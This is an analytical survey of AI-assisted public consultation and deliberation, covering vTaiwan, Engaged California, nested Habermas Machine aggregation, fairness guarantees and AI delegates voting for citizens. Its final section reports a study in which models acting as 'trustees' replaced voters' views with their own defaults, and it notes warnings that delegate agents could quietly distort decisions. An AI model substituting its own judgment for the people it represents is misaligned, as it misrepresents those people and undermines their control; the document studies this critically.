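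Gardels also has a stake in the subject. He edits Noema and co-founded its publisher, the Berggruen Institute, which helped set up a newer project of the same kind, Engaged California. Repeating the number in Noema therefore adds no independent support for it, though it may still be correct.

The claim also leaves out what happened to vTaiwan later. Jason Hsu, a former legislator who otherwise thinks well of the platform, said that nobody had used it for a major decision since 2018, according to an interviewer who put the criticism to Tang. PDIS, Tang's office in the Taiwanese government, published the interview. The civic organisation People Powered reports that vTaiwan now runs entirely on volunteers, without direct government support. *vTaiwanは2025年現在は政府支援を受けていない* (2025), a page of notes whose title means "vTaiwan has no government support as of 2025", quotes that report.

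If Hsu is right, most of vTaiwan's successes came in its first three years, when ministers were committed to it. The software still works and the volunteers are still keen, so the most likely explanation for the decline is that officials stopped bringing it important decisions. The 80% figure at best describes how vTaiwan did while the government backed it, and it doesn't estimate the chance that a similar platform would succeed elsewhere.

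### Engaged California

Engaged California, a program of the state's Office of Data and Innovation, began in February 2025. California has about 39 million people, but the first exercise dealt with a local disaster, the fires that had burned Altadena and Pacific Palisades the month before. The state chose the subject, and affected residents proposed topics within it. AI sorted thousands of comments into themes. Participants, who had access to experts, then discussed the proposals online and ranked them.

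The process produced 19 categories of proposals and five top priorities, which included burying power lines, improving the water supply in areas likely to burn and streamlining emergency communications. Gardels reports that state, county and city agencies then set out what they were doing or would do about each recommendation. Most consultations get less of a response than this, which meets the OECD's standard. The agencies still have to complete the work, and burying power lines takes years.

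Gardels concluded that the project had "proven itself" only a week after the exercise ended, too soon to know whether it had led to any cables being buried. He also gives no number of participants, so readers can't work out what share of the affected residents, or of the state's population, took part. These residents had just lived through the fires, which gave them an unusually strong reason to join in. A statewide question about pensions or water prices might interest them far less.

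### Broad listening in Japan

Takahiro Anno, a Japanese AI engineer and novelist, wants politicians to use "broad listening", the reverse of broadcasting, in which software condenses what many people say until a politician can take it in. When he ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024, software grouped the public's comments and his team revised his manifesto in response. He came fifth, with about 150,000 votes. His party, Team Mirai, won a seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament in 2025 and 11 of the 465 seats in the lower house in February 2026. The methods are also spreading between countries. The resources listed in Warren County's plan include a Team Mirai report from September 2025 on an exchange of ideas with Jigsaw.

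Japan has more than 120 million people, but its case is the weakest evidence here about consulting a whole country, because the comments went to a candidate and then a small party, neither of which could turn them into policy. The votes don't measure how many people contributed, and many voters may simply have liked a young engineer. The arrangement does have one advantage over the other cases, which is that a party that listens badly, or only to its supporters, has to face the voters again.

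The table puts the five cases in order of population.

| Case | Who took part | What software did | What people did | Who set the question | Did the result bind anyone? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better Reykjavik (about 140,000 people) | Tens of thousands over some fifteen years | Hosted ideas, arguments and rankings, at first without AI | Residents proposed and ranked ideas | Residents, through their proposals | It guided the city's agenda and local spending | The city carried out hundreds of ideas |
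| Warren County, 2025 (about 150,000) | 7,890, or 5.3% | Mapped votes, sorted ideas, drafted summaries | Volunteers and consultants wrote nine initiatives | The county and its partners | No | Riverfront plans advanced; a land use plan is due by the end of 2027 |
| vTaiwan on alcohol sales, 2016 (23 million) | About 450, or 0.002% | Mapped opinions | Participants looked for rules they could accept | The government and volunteers who ran the platform | No | Across 26 issues, an unsourced figure of over 80% leading to action |
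| Engaged California on the fires, 2025 (39 million) | Affected residents, share unknown | Sorted comments and displayed agreement | Residents discussed and ranked proposals | The state chose the subject, residents the agenda | No | Agencies answered each recommendation |
| Anno and Team Mirai, from 2024 (over 120 million) | Members of the public, share unknown | Grouped comments | Campaign staff revised policies | The candidate, then the party | No | The party entered parliament but doesn't govern |

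### What changes as the numbers grow

The share of people taking part falls steeply from Warren County to Finland to Taiwan. These exercises differed in subject, publicity and length, so population alone may not explain the drop. Bowling Green offers a better comparison because it had held a smaller Polis conversation before its 2025 consultation. *The Bowling Green Civic Assembly Report* counts over 2,000 participants, 600 statements and nearly a quarter of a million votes in that earlier conversation. The 2025 consultation had about four times as many people.

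The average participant cast around 125 votes in the first exercise and 131 in the second. But the number of statements rose more than sixfold, so the average participant went from voting on about a fifth of them to about a thirtieth. In the 2025 vote matrix, 97% of the roughly 31 million cells are empty, so the map of opinions depends far more on the averages used to fill them than it did in the first exercise.

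The 2025 results are still of some use, because an average idea received about 260 votes, enough to separate a popular one from an unpopular one. But each resident saw a smaller share of the conversation. A determined person could read 600 statements in an evening, but hardly anyone will read 3,940, so most participants know the whole conversation only from a software-written summary.

When the organisers took their idea national, they stopped inviting everyone. PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide* describes "We the People", for which the pollster Scott Rasmussen recruited about 2,500 Americans, five from every congressional district, in a sample meant to match the country in age, race, party and education. This solves the problem of who turns up, which Bowling Green could not, but it excludes nearly everyone else in the country. The trade is reasonable, but a project that makes it is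 no longer scaling up mass participation and has returned to something like a very good opinion poll.

AI has made the most progress on sorting responses. The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, and one with 30,000 responses can occupy 25 analysts for three months. The OECD reports that the government's AI tool, Consult, could save an estimated £20 million and 75,000 hours a year if officials used it for every consultation. In tests on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, Consult was good at identifying themes and helped analysts work faster, but it struggled to spot themes missing from its own list. This weakness matters for using the tool at scale, because rare complaints are the easiest to miss. One may appear only once in 30,000 responses, and an analyst who relies on the tool might never see it.

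The wider record is similar. The OECD examined 50 uses of AI in citizen participation in 22 countries. The AI sorted or summarised what people had said in 15 of them and facilitated a discussion in only four. Thirty-two were pilots or one-off projects. The OECD says most were local, and it lists moving from a successful local trial to national use among the unsolved problems. The sample isn't representative, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere.

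In the OECD's 2023 survey, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation, a lower share than in 2021. The OECD accepts that AI can't repair the weak connection between consultations and decisions. vTaiwan's decline fits this view, as does Reykjavik's success, which depended on the city being willing to spend the money.

All of these cases show how the tools can reach people, but hardly any test what happens when software has authority, because no government let it decide anything. Mistakes therefore did little harm. If Sensemaker put a complaint about flooding in the parks category, a volunteer could notice and move it. People also had little reason to cheat. A website that asks for no personal information is fine for collecting wishes about the year 2050, but if its votes determined which farms became housing estates, a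 developer would have good reason to vote many times.

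## Can the method be extended from a room to a nation?

A government that used an AI mediator for a whole country would face problems that a town doesn't have. The simplest is time. If 50 million people each spoke for ten minutes about the national transport budget, one after another, day and night, it would take about 950 years to hear them all.

A country also contains more kinds of people. In a town of 10,000, a problem that affects one person in a thousand affects ten people, who could all go to see the mayor together. In a country of 50 million it affects 50,000 people, most of whom never meet, and there are thousands of such problems. Conflicts last longer too. An argument over a bus route divides neighbours who may be on the same side next month, but a poor rural region may compete with the capital for transport money every year and lose every time. Its residents can't easily leave,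 and they are the only people who know which of their roads flood.

The American political scientists Robert Dahl and Edward Tufte argued in *Size and Democracy* (1973) that citizens of a small community have more influence over its decisions, but the community can decide less. A town of 10,000, for example, can't build a national railway. They concluded that no single size is best for both citizens' influence and the community's ability to act. That is a good reason to leave bus routes to towns and to use a national method only for questions that no town can settle.

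Peixoto (2025) says in *The Algorithmic Hand* that supporters of mass deliberation rarely explain what the extra people are for. He lists seven possible benefits, which require very different numbers of participants. If the aim is for citizens to learn by deliberating, everyone left out misses the benefit, but a few thousand people are plenty for an accurate sample of opinion. A random group of 99, the size of the Irish Citizens' Assembly, has about a one in seven chance of including nobody from a minority that makes up 2% of the population. In a random group of 1,000 that chance is practically zero, so including the rest of a population of 50 million would improve the sample very little.

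People who had no part in a decision may also refuse to accept it. In Ireland, the assembly's proposals on abortion gained political force when the public approved them in a referendum. This arrangement combined deliberation with mass participation, but most voters had not deliberated.

### Fishkin's trilemma

The political scientist James Fishkin argues that it is hard to achieve mass participation, political equality and real deliberation together. Tessler and colleagues explain that familiar methods each give up one of the three. A referendum gives everyone an equal vote, but many voters won't have thought much about the question. An open online forum lets everyone argue, but organised groups and people with plenty of free time can dominate it. A citizens' assembly treats its members equally and gives them time to think, but it leaves out nearly everyone.

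People have often hoped that a new machine would remove the problem. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought an ideal republic could have no more than a few thousand people. Peixoto recounts that a philosopher in revolutionary France hoped the optical telegraph would overcome this limit, and that in 1919 the San Francisco Chronicle expected the telephone to revive the participation of ancient Athens. These inventions made it easier to talk to people far away, but listening to each person still took just as long.

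*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI can prompt people to reflect, translate for them and summarise their contributions at little extra cost per person, without making judgements on their behalf. But this doesn't save participants time or effort. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) point out in *HABERMOLT* that people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. At the Habermas Machine's pace of 15 minutes per question, 50 million people would spend 12.5 million hours on one question. A country could ask everyone about a few important matters each year, but not about every line of a budget, unless AI delegates took part on people's behalf.

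### Tables, clusters and a nation

The most direct method would be to give one model all the opinions at once. Opinions in the Habermas Machine experiment averaged 65 words, so 1,000 residents would write about as much as a short novel. Fifty million people would write more than three billion words. Tessler and colleagues report that the amount of text the largest models can process at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025, and they think length may eventually stop being an obstacle. Even then, no person could read all the opinions to check the result.

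They therefore suggest hierarchical aggregation: finding agreement in small groups, then among groups, then among groups of groups. In their example, 1,000 residents sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the AI mediator finds a common statement for each table. It then looks for agreement among the tables in each of ten clusters, and then among the clusters. Researchers had earlier used a similar method to summarise whole books with a version of GPT-3 that could take in only about 1,500 words at a time.

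For 50 million people, the first round would produce five million statements. Each later round would divide the number by ten until five statements remained, and the eighth round would merge those into one. A resident could trace her opinion through the eight statements above it. If they were as long as the ones in the experiment, she would have to read about 1,000 words to find the round in which her point disappeared. This is an advantage over a single summary of everyone's opinions, where she could see that her point was missing but not why.

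The proposal leaves open who speaks for a table after the first round. All ten members could return to criticise each new statement, but that would take eight sittings. They could instead send one member to the next round. Brazil's national policy conferences, which Peixoto cites as an example of mass participation without new technology, work somewhat like this. Local meetings send proposals and delegates to state meetings, and then to a national one. Software could also predict what each table would think of a draft, but residents would then take part in only one of the eight rounds.

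Every round also loses some of what mattered in the statements below it. If each round preserved 95%, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 86% would survive the three rounds needed for 1,000 people, and about 66% would survive eight rounds.

A rare point may do much better or much worse than this average. Suppose one person in a thousand mentions that wheelchair users can't board the trains. The point will come up at about one table in a hundred, and at first it will usually appear in only one of the ten statements the mediator merges. If the mediator keeps such a point half the time, the share of statements that mention it grows about fivefold in each early round, because every merger spreads it to a larger group. If the mediator keeps it one time in twenty, the share halves in each round and the point almost certainly vanishes. The share grows only if the mediator keeps the point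 more than one time in ten. Researchers could measure how often the mediator keeps rare points at a handful of tables before anyone tried the method on a country. They would have to allow for statement length, though, because a 126-word text can fit only a few points, not thousands of rare ones.

The organisers must also decide whether to seat neighbours together or seat people at random. Neighbours can correct one another about their own roads, but their views are combined with those of other regions only in the last rounds, when software merges a few statements from across the country. With random seating, people at every table have to weigh the interests of city and countryside from the start, but hardly anyone there can tell whether a claim about a flooded road is true.

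Political parties already combine opinions in layers. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) notes that a party's agreed position may represent only some of its politicians' views. In its experiment, AI agents standing in for individual lawmakers comment on drafts of a common position, and the researchers then measure whether the result represents the party's different groups. A national mediator would need a similar check in every round, because a view lost in one round can't be recovered later.

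### How 27 people can outvote 98

Suppose 125 people have to choose between a railway and a motorway. They sit in 25 groups of five, and each group reports the choice of its majority. Every five groups form a cluster, which reports the choice of most of its groups, and the majority of the five clusters decides. The railway wins if three clusters choose it, which takes three groups in each of those clusters and three people in each of those groups. So 27 supporters in the right places can defeat 98 opponents.

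At a table of ten, six people make a majority. The table shows how this problem and the total loss, at an illustrative 5% per round, grow with the population.

| People | Rounds | Statements written | Share surviving if each round keeps 95% | Smallest share of people who could win by nested majorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 111 | 86% | 21.6% |
| 100,000 | 5 | 11,111 | 77% | 7.8% |
| 50 million | 8 | about 5.6 million | 66% | 1.7% |

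In the largest case, about 840,000 people could impose their choice on 50 million. Random seating is very unlikely to produce this result, and even the 27 supporters among 125 people would have less than a one in a million chance of winning. But seating people by region or letting friends sit together makes lopsided groups much more common, and whoever assigns the seats has the same kind of power as someone who draws electoral districts.

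The Habermas Machine uses rankings to try to write a compromise, rather than counting one vote per table. Nobody has shown that nesting it would let a small minority win, so the arithmetic only describes a risk to test. In the original experiment, the revised statements gave minorities somewhat more weight than their share of the group, and that extra weight might also build up over eight rounds.

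### What formal work can guarantee

Mathematicians have tried to find methods that are fair to every group in every case, not just on average. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) first assume a language model that answers certain questions perfectly, and prove what a procedure relying on it would guarantee. They then test how close real models come to answering perfectly.

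The procedure produces a short list of statements. It uses the model to estimate how much a given person would agree with a given statement and to write new statements that would please a given number of people as much as possible. With 50 million people and a list of five, it would look for the statement that best satisfies some group of ten million, judged by the least satisfied person in that group. It would then assign those ten million people to the statement and repeat the search among the rest.

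Fish and colleagues prove that the result has a property they call balanced justified representation. Suppose there are ten million people who would all give some statement about rural roads at least eight out of ten. The procedure must then assign at least one of them a statement that they rate at eight or higher. This is a weak guarantee, because it holds even if everyone else in the group gets a statement they rate at three. Groups smaller than ten million have no guarantee, and protecting a group of 50,000 would take a list of 1,000 statements.

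Another problem for the proof is the length of the request for a new statement, which has to describe everyone the statement might represent and so grows with the population. Fish and colleagues show that no procedure can avoid this growth and keep the guarantee without making an astronomical number of requests, unless people's opinions follow a sufficiently simple pattern. If they do, describing a random sample of people is very likely to be enough, and the sample doesn't have to grow with the population. The proof doesn't establish whether the opinions of a whole country are that simple.

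In a trial, 100 Americans wrote their views on abortion policy, and the procedure turned them into five statements. The researchers then recruited another 100 people and matched 20 to each statement. Of the second group, 84 thought their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented. The result is impressive for such a divisive subject, but it was possible partly because people who disagreed could have different statements, whereas a parliament that received five statements about the railway would still have to make one decision on whether to build it.

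For cases that need a single statement, *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) uses the proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It lets every group block statements in proportion to the group's size. If 30% of the people all prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to a certain draft, that draft can't win. A group of 1% can block a draft only if its members all prefer more than 99% of the possible statements to that draft.

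Chooi and colleagues think that the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, is unsuited to finding common ground because it lets a slight majority override everyone else. They imagine a model writing 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. People regard the neutral statements as interchangeable, and 51% slightly prefer the insulting one. The Schulze method, which prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote, in effect treats this as a contest between two options, and the insulting statement wins. Under the proportional veto core, the insulted minority could block that statement even if they were only 2% of the population.

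Their procedure for finding an acceptable statement starts with a large number of possible statements. A person picked at random removes the one they like least, then another randomly picked person does the same, until one statement remains. The number of people needed doesn't depend on the size of the population, so it is the same for a city and for a country of 50 million. For example, their formula requires about 10,800 statements and nearly as many random picks to be 95% sure of finding an acceptable statement, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. With that tolerance, a group of 30% of the population could block a statement only if it preferred more than 80% of the alternatives.

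This may be the best argument that a fair national statement is possible, because the procedure needs no nesting. But the first person would have to find the worst of 10,800 statements, which nobody could do in an evening. In practice the organisers would have to use fewer statements or have a model predict people's choices, which would make the guarantee depend on those predictions. The procedure also handles a large population by sampling it, as an opinion poll does, so about 99.98% of people would play no part.

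The guarantee also depends on where the statements come from. If nearly all of them favour the capital, a rural group can't find enough acceptable alternatives to block one of them. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters would have to accept the source as fair. One of their suggestions is to pick random citizens and have a model write a statement from each one's point of view.

They tested these ideas with 100 voters simulated by a language model. A veto rule given only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements almost always picked a statement that no group among the full 100 could block. The Schulze method was further from this standard, but usually by about one percentage point or less, so its weakness is more in rare bad cases than in its average performance. Language models that wrote their own compromise also did fairly well, except when all the simulated voters were conservative.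 On abortion, their statements then missed the standard by 11 to 28 percentage points, depending on what information the models were given about the voters. Real conservatives might respond differently, but the result suggests that a mediator that works for the whole nation could do badly in a region with unusual views.

### Bland statements

The more people a mediator must get to agree, the stronger the pressure to make its statements vague. Tessler and colleagues warn that training a system to win endorsement from very large groups could produce short, bland statements. For example, a national mediator might write "good transport for every region".

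Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a single statement, using opinions that AI agents had written for their users in ten online deliberations. Two AI judges scored how well each statement represented the opinions and how useful it would be to a policymaker, with usefulness running from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy. The judges gave the most representative method, which used Schulze rankings, only 2.2 and 1.5 for usefulness. They gave 3.9 and 2.9 to statements from a model that had just been told to be specific.

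The judges disagreed about whether this extra detail made the statement less representative. One judge rated the specific statement more representative than an ordinary summary in 26% of the clear cases, and the other did so in 87%. A detailed statement plausibly pleases fewer people, but this test can't show how many fewer.

Low and colleagues suggest taking the most representative statement and having a model rewrite it with more detail. But people who endorsed "good transport for every region" haven't endorsed a railway from the capital to the coast, so the organisers would have to ask them again about the new text.

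### Checking a summary of a million views

Tessler and colleagues point out that it is already hard to check a statement based on 1,000 opinions, for example for views that nobody expressed. They suggest using AI to criticise the summary, and cite an experiment in which people found more flaws in summaries when a model helped them. They also see hierarchical aggregation as a way to check statements, because a person can compare one table's statement with ten opinions.

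*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well models summarise larger numbers of opinions. The researchers collected 300 Americans' opinions on each of ten questions about public policy and technology. Another 4,500 people wrote their own views and rated the models' summaries. The researchers compared 18 models and found that the models consistently gave too little space to minority views.

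General-purpose models were poor at judging the summaries. The correlation between their ratings and people's never exceeded 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers trained a specialised judge that reached about 0.48. It compared a summary with one opinion in 0.03 seconds, while most of the other models took more than eight seconds. Working through a million opinions one at a time would take the specialised judge about eight hours and a slower model about three months. Engineers can therefore solve the speed problem, but a correlation of 0.48 is too low to rely on the judge alone. The finding about minority views rests partly on this judge, so the exact size of that effect is uncertain.

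People could do some of the checking themselves. The organisers could help them catch invented opinions by linking every claim in the summary to the comments behind it. If 5% of the links were false, an auditor who checked 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false link, whether the summary covered a thousand people or a million.

Omissions are harder to catch. An auditor could read comments at random and check whether the summary reflects them, but would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing a view held by one person in a thousand, and about 300,000 for a view held by one in 100,000. People with very rare problems would have to look for their own comments and complain if they were missing, so they would need access to the intermediate statements and someone obliged to answer their complaints.

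Neither check shows whether the public supports the final statement. The government could find out by asking a random sample of 1,000 people, which would measure support to within about three percentage points. But the people in the sample might approve of a statement that leaves out the wheelchair users, because most of them wouldn't know that anything was missing.

### Tests with large groups

A limited search of the literature found no trial of hierarchical aggregation among citizens, and Tessler and colleagues say it still needs testing in real settings. In their original experiment, the machine never combined more than five people's opinions into one statement. Fish and colleagues combined the opinions of 100 people, and the study of summaries had 300 for each question. The Bowling Green consultation was much larger, but it used Polis, which doesn't write joint statements.

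Holding many small discussions at once is easier. Tessler and colleagues describe a study of a Stanford University online platform where software moderated the discussions. Participants rated these discussions as equal in quality to ones with human moderators. A country could run millions of software-moderated discussions in parallel if enough people wanted to join, but nobody appears to have tried merging the results.

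A first trial could use the 1,000 residents in Tessler and colleagues' example. It should compare the nested method with simpler ones, such as giving a model all 1,000 opinions at once and letting residents choose the best of several drafts. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites research in which complicated ways of combining several models' outputs did much worse than picking the best of several answers. The researchers could also sort the 1,000 opinions into different groups and run the nested method again. If regrouping changed the result, for example from a railway to a motorway, it would be too early to try the method on a country.

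## Could an AI stand in for each citizen?

Even with an AI mediator, people need time to take part. At the Habermas Machine's pace, a citizen who wanted a say on 100 questions a year would spend 25 hours on them. An AI delegate would do most of this for the citizen, even while they were at work or asleep.

### From augmented democracy to digital representatives

César Hidalgo proposed such delegates in 2018 and called the idea augmented democracy. It starts from the complaint that political parties make voters choose whole programmes, so someone who likes one party's railway policy and another's tax policy can't vote for both. Parties bundle policies partly because few people have time to judge each one. If software did the judging, citizens could choose policy by policy. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* therefore places the idea between representative and direct democracy.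 Augmented democracy also differs from Altman's single AI president because each citizen would control a separate delegate.

In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) tested whether language models could predict people's choices between policies. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers had compared pairs of policies from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six models on data from half of the volunteers, then used them to predict the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political leaning. The best model was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

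A tougher baseline, which the researchers call the bundle rule, assumes that people on the left always prefer Lula's proposals and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. When left-wing volunteers picked one of Lula's proposals over one he had not made, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model at least 80%. The models also predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, where the rule makes no prediction. They had therefore learned more than party loyalty. But two people with the same details would get the same prediction, so each "delegate" described a type of voter more than a particular person.

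In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) argue that a good delegate should leave the group with a result as good for its members as if the person it represents had taken part, even if it doesn't repeat that person's words. They trained delegates on data from the Habermas Machine experiments to write participants' critiques of a draft statement. When the delegates' critiques replaced everyone's own, the revised statements scored about as well as before. However, the scores came from a model that predicts agreement, and the researchers didn't check them by asking people.

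This definition is too easy to satisfy in a large group. In a vote among 50 million people, a delegate that voted by coin toss would almost never change the result, so it would count as a good representative of its citizen. A national system would have to test all the delegates together and also check each one against its own citizen. Jarrett and colleagues intended their delegates for simulations, and say they don't advocate using the delegates as substitutes for human accountability.

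### How Habermolt works

Low and colleagues opened a website, Habermolt, where anyone can have an AI agent take part in discussions on their behalf. When they described it in May 2026, it had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

A new user chats with the agent, which asks about their values and saves what it learns in a written memory. The agent uses the same memory for every subject, but users who care about a particular question can ask for a longer interview on it. Otherwise the agent works alone. It looks through the open deliberations at intervals the user chooses, joins those where it judges it knows the user well enough, and writes an opinion of two to four sentences. It is instructed to admit when the memory gives no clear signal.

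The agents can read one another's opinions, and any agent can propose a joint statement if it judges that an important position is missing. Every agent ranks all the proposed statements, and the Schulze method picks the winner. A deliberation has no fixed end. When a new statement arrives, the platform puts it in the middle of each agent's ranking until that agent is next active and moves it up or down. Like users of the Habermas Machine, the agents don't question one another.

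Users can edit their agent's memory, opinions, rankings and proposed statements, and the platform then recalculates the winner. Because users are usually absent when the agent acts, a weekly email shows them one of its recent actions. A separate model picks the action that seems most likely to misrepresent them.

### What the trial found

Low and colleagues used software to measure how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means most similar. Opinions that agents wrote alone averaged 0.745, and opinions that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. Only 33 opinions followed interviews, and the people who asked to be interviewed may have been unusual, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But in one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents working alone began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". People who agree don't usually start their sentences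 identically, so the agents were probably repeating what the model tends to write about the subject.

Longer memories didn't fix this. Agents with more information about their users wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more alike.

Only eight of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many had probably never looked. The few who did ask for changes often wanted weaker claims. One user had the agent change "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure". This may be partly because the agents are instructed to make a clear claim in the first sentence and not to use "however" or similar hedges. Another user complained, "I don't even know what this is saying." A third gave up because the agent accepted a criticism of its argument for world government but kept the conclusion.

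Low and colleagues admit several other limits. A correction changes the agent's memory and future opinions, but the same mistake stays in every earlier deliberation until the user finds it. Users therefore have more to correct as their agents do more. The platform also can't tell whether a user is correcting an error or has changed their mind. Low and colleagues warn that agents could quietly distort a collective decision while making it look as if many people had taken part.

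### How well can models predict one person's views?

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested digital twins, which are models that imitate particular people. They gave each twin its person's answers to more than 500 questions, then asked both the twins and the people new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. They scored accuracy as 1 minus the gap between the twin's answer and the person's, with the gap measured as a fraction of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833.

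| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 |
| Nothing | 0.734 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 |

The twins were 75% accurate, but a model that knew nothing about the person did almost as well. The 500 answers did help the twins distinguish between people, but the correlation between the twins' answers and those of their human counterparts was still only about 0.20. Averaging many twins did not solve the problem either. Peng and colleagues calculate that the average twin answer was about as far from the average human answer as the average from a poll of ten people would be.

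Many of those questions had nothing to do with politics, which may be easier to predict. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) reports that three models predicted a person's exact answer to political questions 35% to 41% of the time, and were right 67% to 73% of the time on a simpler two-category score. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that models were most accurate on questions closely tied to party, such as how well the government is doing, and less accurate on questions of personal judgement. On a question about strong leaders, the models' answers varied less than half as much as people's.

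AI delegates seem to be most accurate when knowing a citizen's party is nearly enough to predict their views. This is a problem for augmented democracy, which promises to free citizens from parties' bundles of policies. The problem isn't absolute, because the Brazilian models also predicted many choices within one candidate's programme. But citizens with unusual views, who have the most to gain from a personal delegate, may get some of the least accurate ones.

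Better information improves a model's predictions. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, had an AI interview 90 Americans about the minimum wage and about hiring foreign workers. From the transcripts, a model predicted their votes on two policies with an average accuracy of 82%. It was wrong almost one time in five, even though it could often have taken the answer directly from the transcript. If four fifths of the people were on the same side, 82% would be barely better than always guessing that side.

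The models also make more errors for some groups than for others. Gudiño and colleagues found lower accuracy for conservatives and centrists than for liberals, and for people without a college education than for those with one, even after giving the models equal numbers of people from each group. The models they tested are now old, but *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) describes wider evidence that models match the opinions of liberal, well-educated and high-income people best, and that telling a model which group to represent doesn't fully correct this.

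### Why 97% accuracy can pick the wrong winner

Suppose 51% of voters want a railway and 49% want a motorway. AI delegates vote on their behalf, but cast the wrong vote for 5% of railway supporters and 1% of motorway supporters. The railway loses 2.55 percentage points and gains 0.49, so the motorway wins with 51.06% of the vote.

| | Railway | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| What people want | 51.00% | 49.00% |
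| Delegates misreport 5% of railway supporters and 1% of motorway supporters | 48.94% | 51.06% |
| Delegates misreport 5% of each side at random | 50.90% | 49.10% |

In the second row, the delegates are right about 97% of the time and still reverse the result. If the errors were random and equally common on both sides, the delegates could be wrong far more often without changing the outcome. Delegates that were wrong 40% of the time would report 50.2% for the railway, and with 50 million voters, it would almost certainly still win. A larger population makes random errors matter less, but it doesn't cancel errors that lean the same way. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) makes a similar point about digital twins, whose individual failures carry over when researchers combine the twins into groups.

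Real models do make errors that lean one way. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes, immigration and climate change, and asked which party each should support. For just under 70% of the voters, its advice matched a standard calculation based on experts' ratings of the parties. But Gemini recommended the AfD, a far-right party, about one and a half times as often as the calculation did, and hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. The calculation covers only three issues and can't establish how anyone should vote, but the gap is much too large to be random error in a sample of that size.

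The direction of the lean is hard to predict. Most conversational models give left-of-centre answers when asked for their own opinions, which might have suggested that Gemini would favour the left. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested nine models by giving them the official booklets for 48 Swiss federal votes and having them cast their own votes. Two voted No on 83% to 94% of the proposals, whichever political side the proposals came from. The models' consistency across languages ranged from 50% to 98%. If delegates fell back on such habits when they knew too little about their citizens, the delegates of a French speaker and a German speaker with the same views might vote differently.

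A government could check for shared errors by asking a random sample of 1,000 people to vote directly and comparing their votes with their delegates'. For the delegates in the second row, this would measure the two-point shift to within about one point. But if delegates were wrong a quarter of the time, roughly as often as the best model in the Brazilian test, it would measure the shift only to within about three points. Using the sample's own votes as an opinion poll would then work just as well.

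It may be cheaper to estimate public opinion without simulating each citizen. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) found that asking a model to predict the spread of answers in a group was more accurate and cost much less than simulating its members one by one. The better argument for delegates is that each citizen would control one, but that control depends on citizens knowing what their delegates do.

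### Should a delegate cast the vote?

People often work out what they think by arguing. The shopkeeper might oppose any change to the bus route until she hears a patient describe missing treatment, then accept moving half the buses. A delegate that knew only her original view would keep voting against the compromise. Low and colleagues recognise this problem. On Habermolt, the agents do most of the deliberating while their users are away, and nobody knows how often users change their minds after reading the result.

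AI can expose people to other views without voting on their behalf. Ravi and colleagues' system plays recordings of real interviewees explaining why they would support or oppose a policy. In a trial with 44 students, those who could hear the reasons reported understanding other perspectives better than those who saw only predicted levels of support. Before a vote, a delegate could similarly show the shopkeeper how it would vote and the best reason against that choice, then wait for her to confirm.

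At two minutes each, reviewing 100 votes would take her a little over three hours a year instead of 25. But the record of corrections on Habermolt suggests that many people wouldn't do even that, so somebody would have to decide whether unconfirmed votes count. If they did, most votes might be ones that no citizen had seen. If they didn't, power would return to people with time to check, which is the problem that delegates were supposed to solve. Asking citizens only about the votes where the delegate is unsure would save time, but it would miss the votes where the delegate is confident and wrong.

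A delegate can also drift away from its citizen's opinions, especially if its designers want it to serve her interests. Edmund Burke told voters in 1774 that a representative who gave up his own judgement for their opinion would betray them. Political theorists call a representative who follows his own judgement a trustee. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two roles using 100 invented American voters. Models acting as delegates predicted how each voter would vote. As trustees, they estimated how good each outcome would be for that voter, with most of the weight on the long term, and voted accordingly.

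On contested questions, the second method moved votes towards the position each model took when it had no voter to represent. With one model, Claude Sonnet, agreement with this default rose from 57% to 72%. Across the models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The shifts were largest for Republican and low-income voters. The method has some value, since it also moved votes towards expert opinion where experts largely agree, for example on cutting carbon emissions. But on disputed questions, the model's judgement of what was good for the voter became largely its own opinion. The voters were invented and the models are no longer new, so the figures might differ for real citizens and current models. It would still be safer to restrict delegates to opinions that people have expressed.

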